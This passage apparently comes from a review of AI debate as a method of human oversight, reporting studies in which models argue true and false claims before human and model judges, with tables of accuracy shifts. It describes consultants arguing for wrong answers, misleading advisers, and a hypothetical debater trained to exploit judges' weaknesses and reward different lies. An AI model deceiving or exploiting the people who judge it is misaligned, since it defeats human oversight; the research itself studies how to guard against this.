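In October 2026, Carro and colleagues published the most direct comparison so far. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological topics such as nuclear fusion and images of black holes. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair over three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. Human and model judges chose a statement before and after reading the debate.

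The study included 507 people in five experiments. In the main one, 92 people read a debate, and their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. In another, 80 people questioned a single consultant. Their accuracy did not change significantly (51.3 per cent before, 48.8 per cent after), but their confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale.

The 16-point gain probably overstates the effect of debate, because that group started unusually low. If all 92 people had ignored the debate and guessed at random, their accuracy would have risen to about 50 per cent. But random guessing doesn't explain why 19 people switched from the wrong statement to the right one and only four switched the other way. If 23 people chosen at random had changed their answers, about nine or ten would have gone from right to wrong.

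People in two of the other experiments also read a debate and gave a verdict before discussing it with anyone. When they are added to the main group, the gain in accuracy is smaller, from 48.5 to 58.6 per cent across 324 people. The discussions that followed did not significantly change accuracy, but they raised confidence.

The model judges gave mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved significantly, Claude Sonnet 4 got worse, though not quite significantly, and three other commercial models hardly changed. Three small open models all got worse, one of them significantly. But the models started with 68 to 93 per cent of their answers right, which left less room to improve and more room to get worse.

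The effect of the starting point can be separated out. If *a* is the share of answers that are right beforehand, *c* the share of wrong answers that debate corrects and *l* the share of right answers that judges abandon, accuracy after the debate is

*a*(1 − *l*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

The table gives these shares for the 92 people and the five commercial models, calculated from the published results.

| Judge | Right before (%) | Right after (%) | Wrong answers corrected (%) | Right answers abandoned (%) |
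|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41 | 58 | 35 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 79 | 18 | 10 |
| GPT-4o | 86 | 85 | 30 | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 85 | 90 | 43 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92 | 91 | 63 | 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93 | 96 | 43 | 0 |

People abandoned right answers about as often as Claude Sonnet 4 did. If their accuracy had started at 85 per cent and they had changed their minds at the same rates, it would have fallen to about 81 per cent. At those rates, debate helps only judges who start below about 77 per cent. Differences in starting accuracy therefore partly explain why people improved and the models didn't.

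The correction rates are rough, since each of these models began with only 14 to 30 wrong answers. The rates might also depend on a judge's initial accuracy, because a judge that is usually right may be less likely to abandon its right answers and may be wrong only on the hardest questions. Some of the answers counted as wrong may be right, since no specialist checked the statements.

The gap in skill between judges and debaters also differed. The human judges knew little about the topics, so the debates gave them new facts. Most of those facts were probably in the model judges' training data, and Claude Sonnet 4 was fairly close in ability to the debaters. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the gap is neither very small nor very large. They call this tentative because they didn't vary the gap directly, and people differ from models in many other ways.

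### Assigned beliefs and real ones

Carro and colleagues assigned beliefs to the model judges to lower their starting point to a human level. For example, they told half of the judges that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. These judges then usually chose the false statement about American policy on supersonic flight. The people in the study already had their own beliefs, right or wrong, about each general topic.

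Among people with a wrong general belief, accuracy rose from 20 to 44 per cent after a debate. With an assigned wrong belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 4 to 20 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 13 to 8 per cent. Before the debate, the models' answers matched their assigned general belief 87 per cent of the time, while people's answers matched theirs 67 per cent of the time.

Assigning a model a belief is a form of role-play and raises the same doubts as role-played obedience. Each model had instructions to answer from the assigned point of view, but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept the false belief may have been persuaded by the argument for it, or may only have been following the first instruction.

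Models made some errors that a person would not be expected to make. Without an assigned belief, the small model Gemma-3-4B was right 68 per cent of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 27 per cent when it came second. The relationship between confidence and accuracy also differed between people and models. People who were at least 75 per cent confident after a debate were right 74 per cent of the time, well above the average. Claude Sonnet 4 judges with an assigned wrong belief were less confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. A developer who used model judges to set a confidence threshold for people could therefore choose a poor one.

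Strongly held beliefs are a harder test. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tested debate on 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. GPT-4o argued about 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. Each group's accuracy rose by seven points after the debates, to 71 per cent for the mainstream group and 69 per cent for the sceptics.

After consultancy, the mainstream judges' accuracy fell from 63 to 56 per cent, while the sceptics' rose from 59 to 64. When a consultant argued against a correct answer, mainstream judges kept that answer only 39.5 per cent of the time, compared with 60.9 per cent for sceptics. Holding the mainstream view therefore gave people little protection against a misleading adviser. The difference between the groups may not be reliable, though, because it wasn't significant once the researchers allowed for repeated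 judgements by the same people.

Model judges then evaluated the same debates. GPT-4o was right 69.8 per cent of the time and the human judges 70.1 per cent, but they agreed in only 67.9 per cent of cases. Since each claim is either true or false, these figures imply that both were wrong in about 14 per cent of cases, so the model was right in roughly half of the cases that people got wrong. A debater trained against GPT-4o would learn to exploit many weaknesses that people don't have, and would have no reason to exploit some that they do.

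The researchers tried to make the models imitate people more closely by giving each one a participant's age, education, politics and views on COVID-19. This raised the models' accuracy to between 77 and 79 per cent but didn't bring their verdicts closer to people's, which they matched 66.1 per cent of the time after debates. Two people would also disagree about some claims, so a fair test of the imitation would compare that figure with how often people agree with each other.

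### What each replacement distorts

Human players differ in strength from the AI they stand in for, and model judges make different errors from the people they replace. In the studies with hidden stories, debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the student players and more than doubled when GPT-4-Turbo replaced the human judges. Each replacement changed the advantage by 12 points, more than the entire advantage measured with people in both roles.

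Both distortions can go in either direction, so researchers can't correct for a stand-in by adjusting the results by a fixed amount. The students were better deceivers than GPT-4, but newer models are more persuasive than champion debaters, at least on political questions. Model judges can be more gullible than people, as GPT-4-Turbo was in consultancy, or can already know the answers, as they did in Carro and colleagues' study.

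Researchers can use model judges to try out many versions of a protocol cheaply, then have people judge a sample of the same transcripts. The sample should include transcripts from versions that didn't help the model judges, since those versions may still help people. It should also be large enough to show which wrong answers people accept, because two judges with the same overall accuracy can reward quite different lies.
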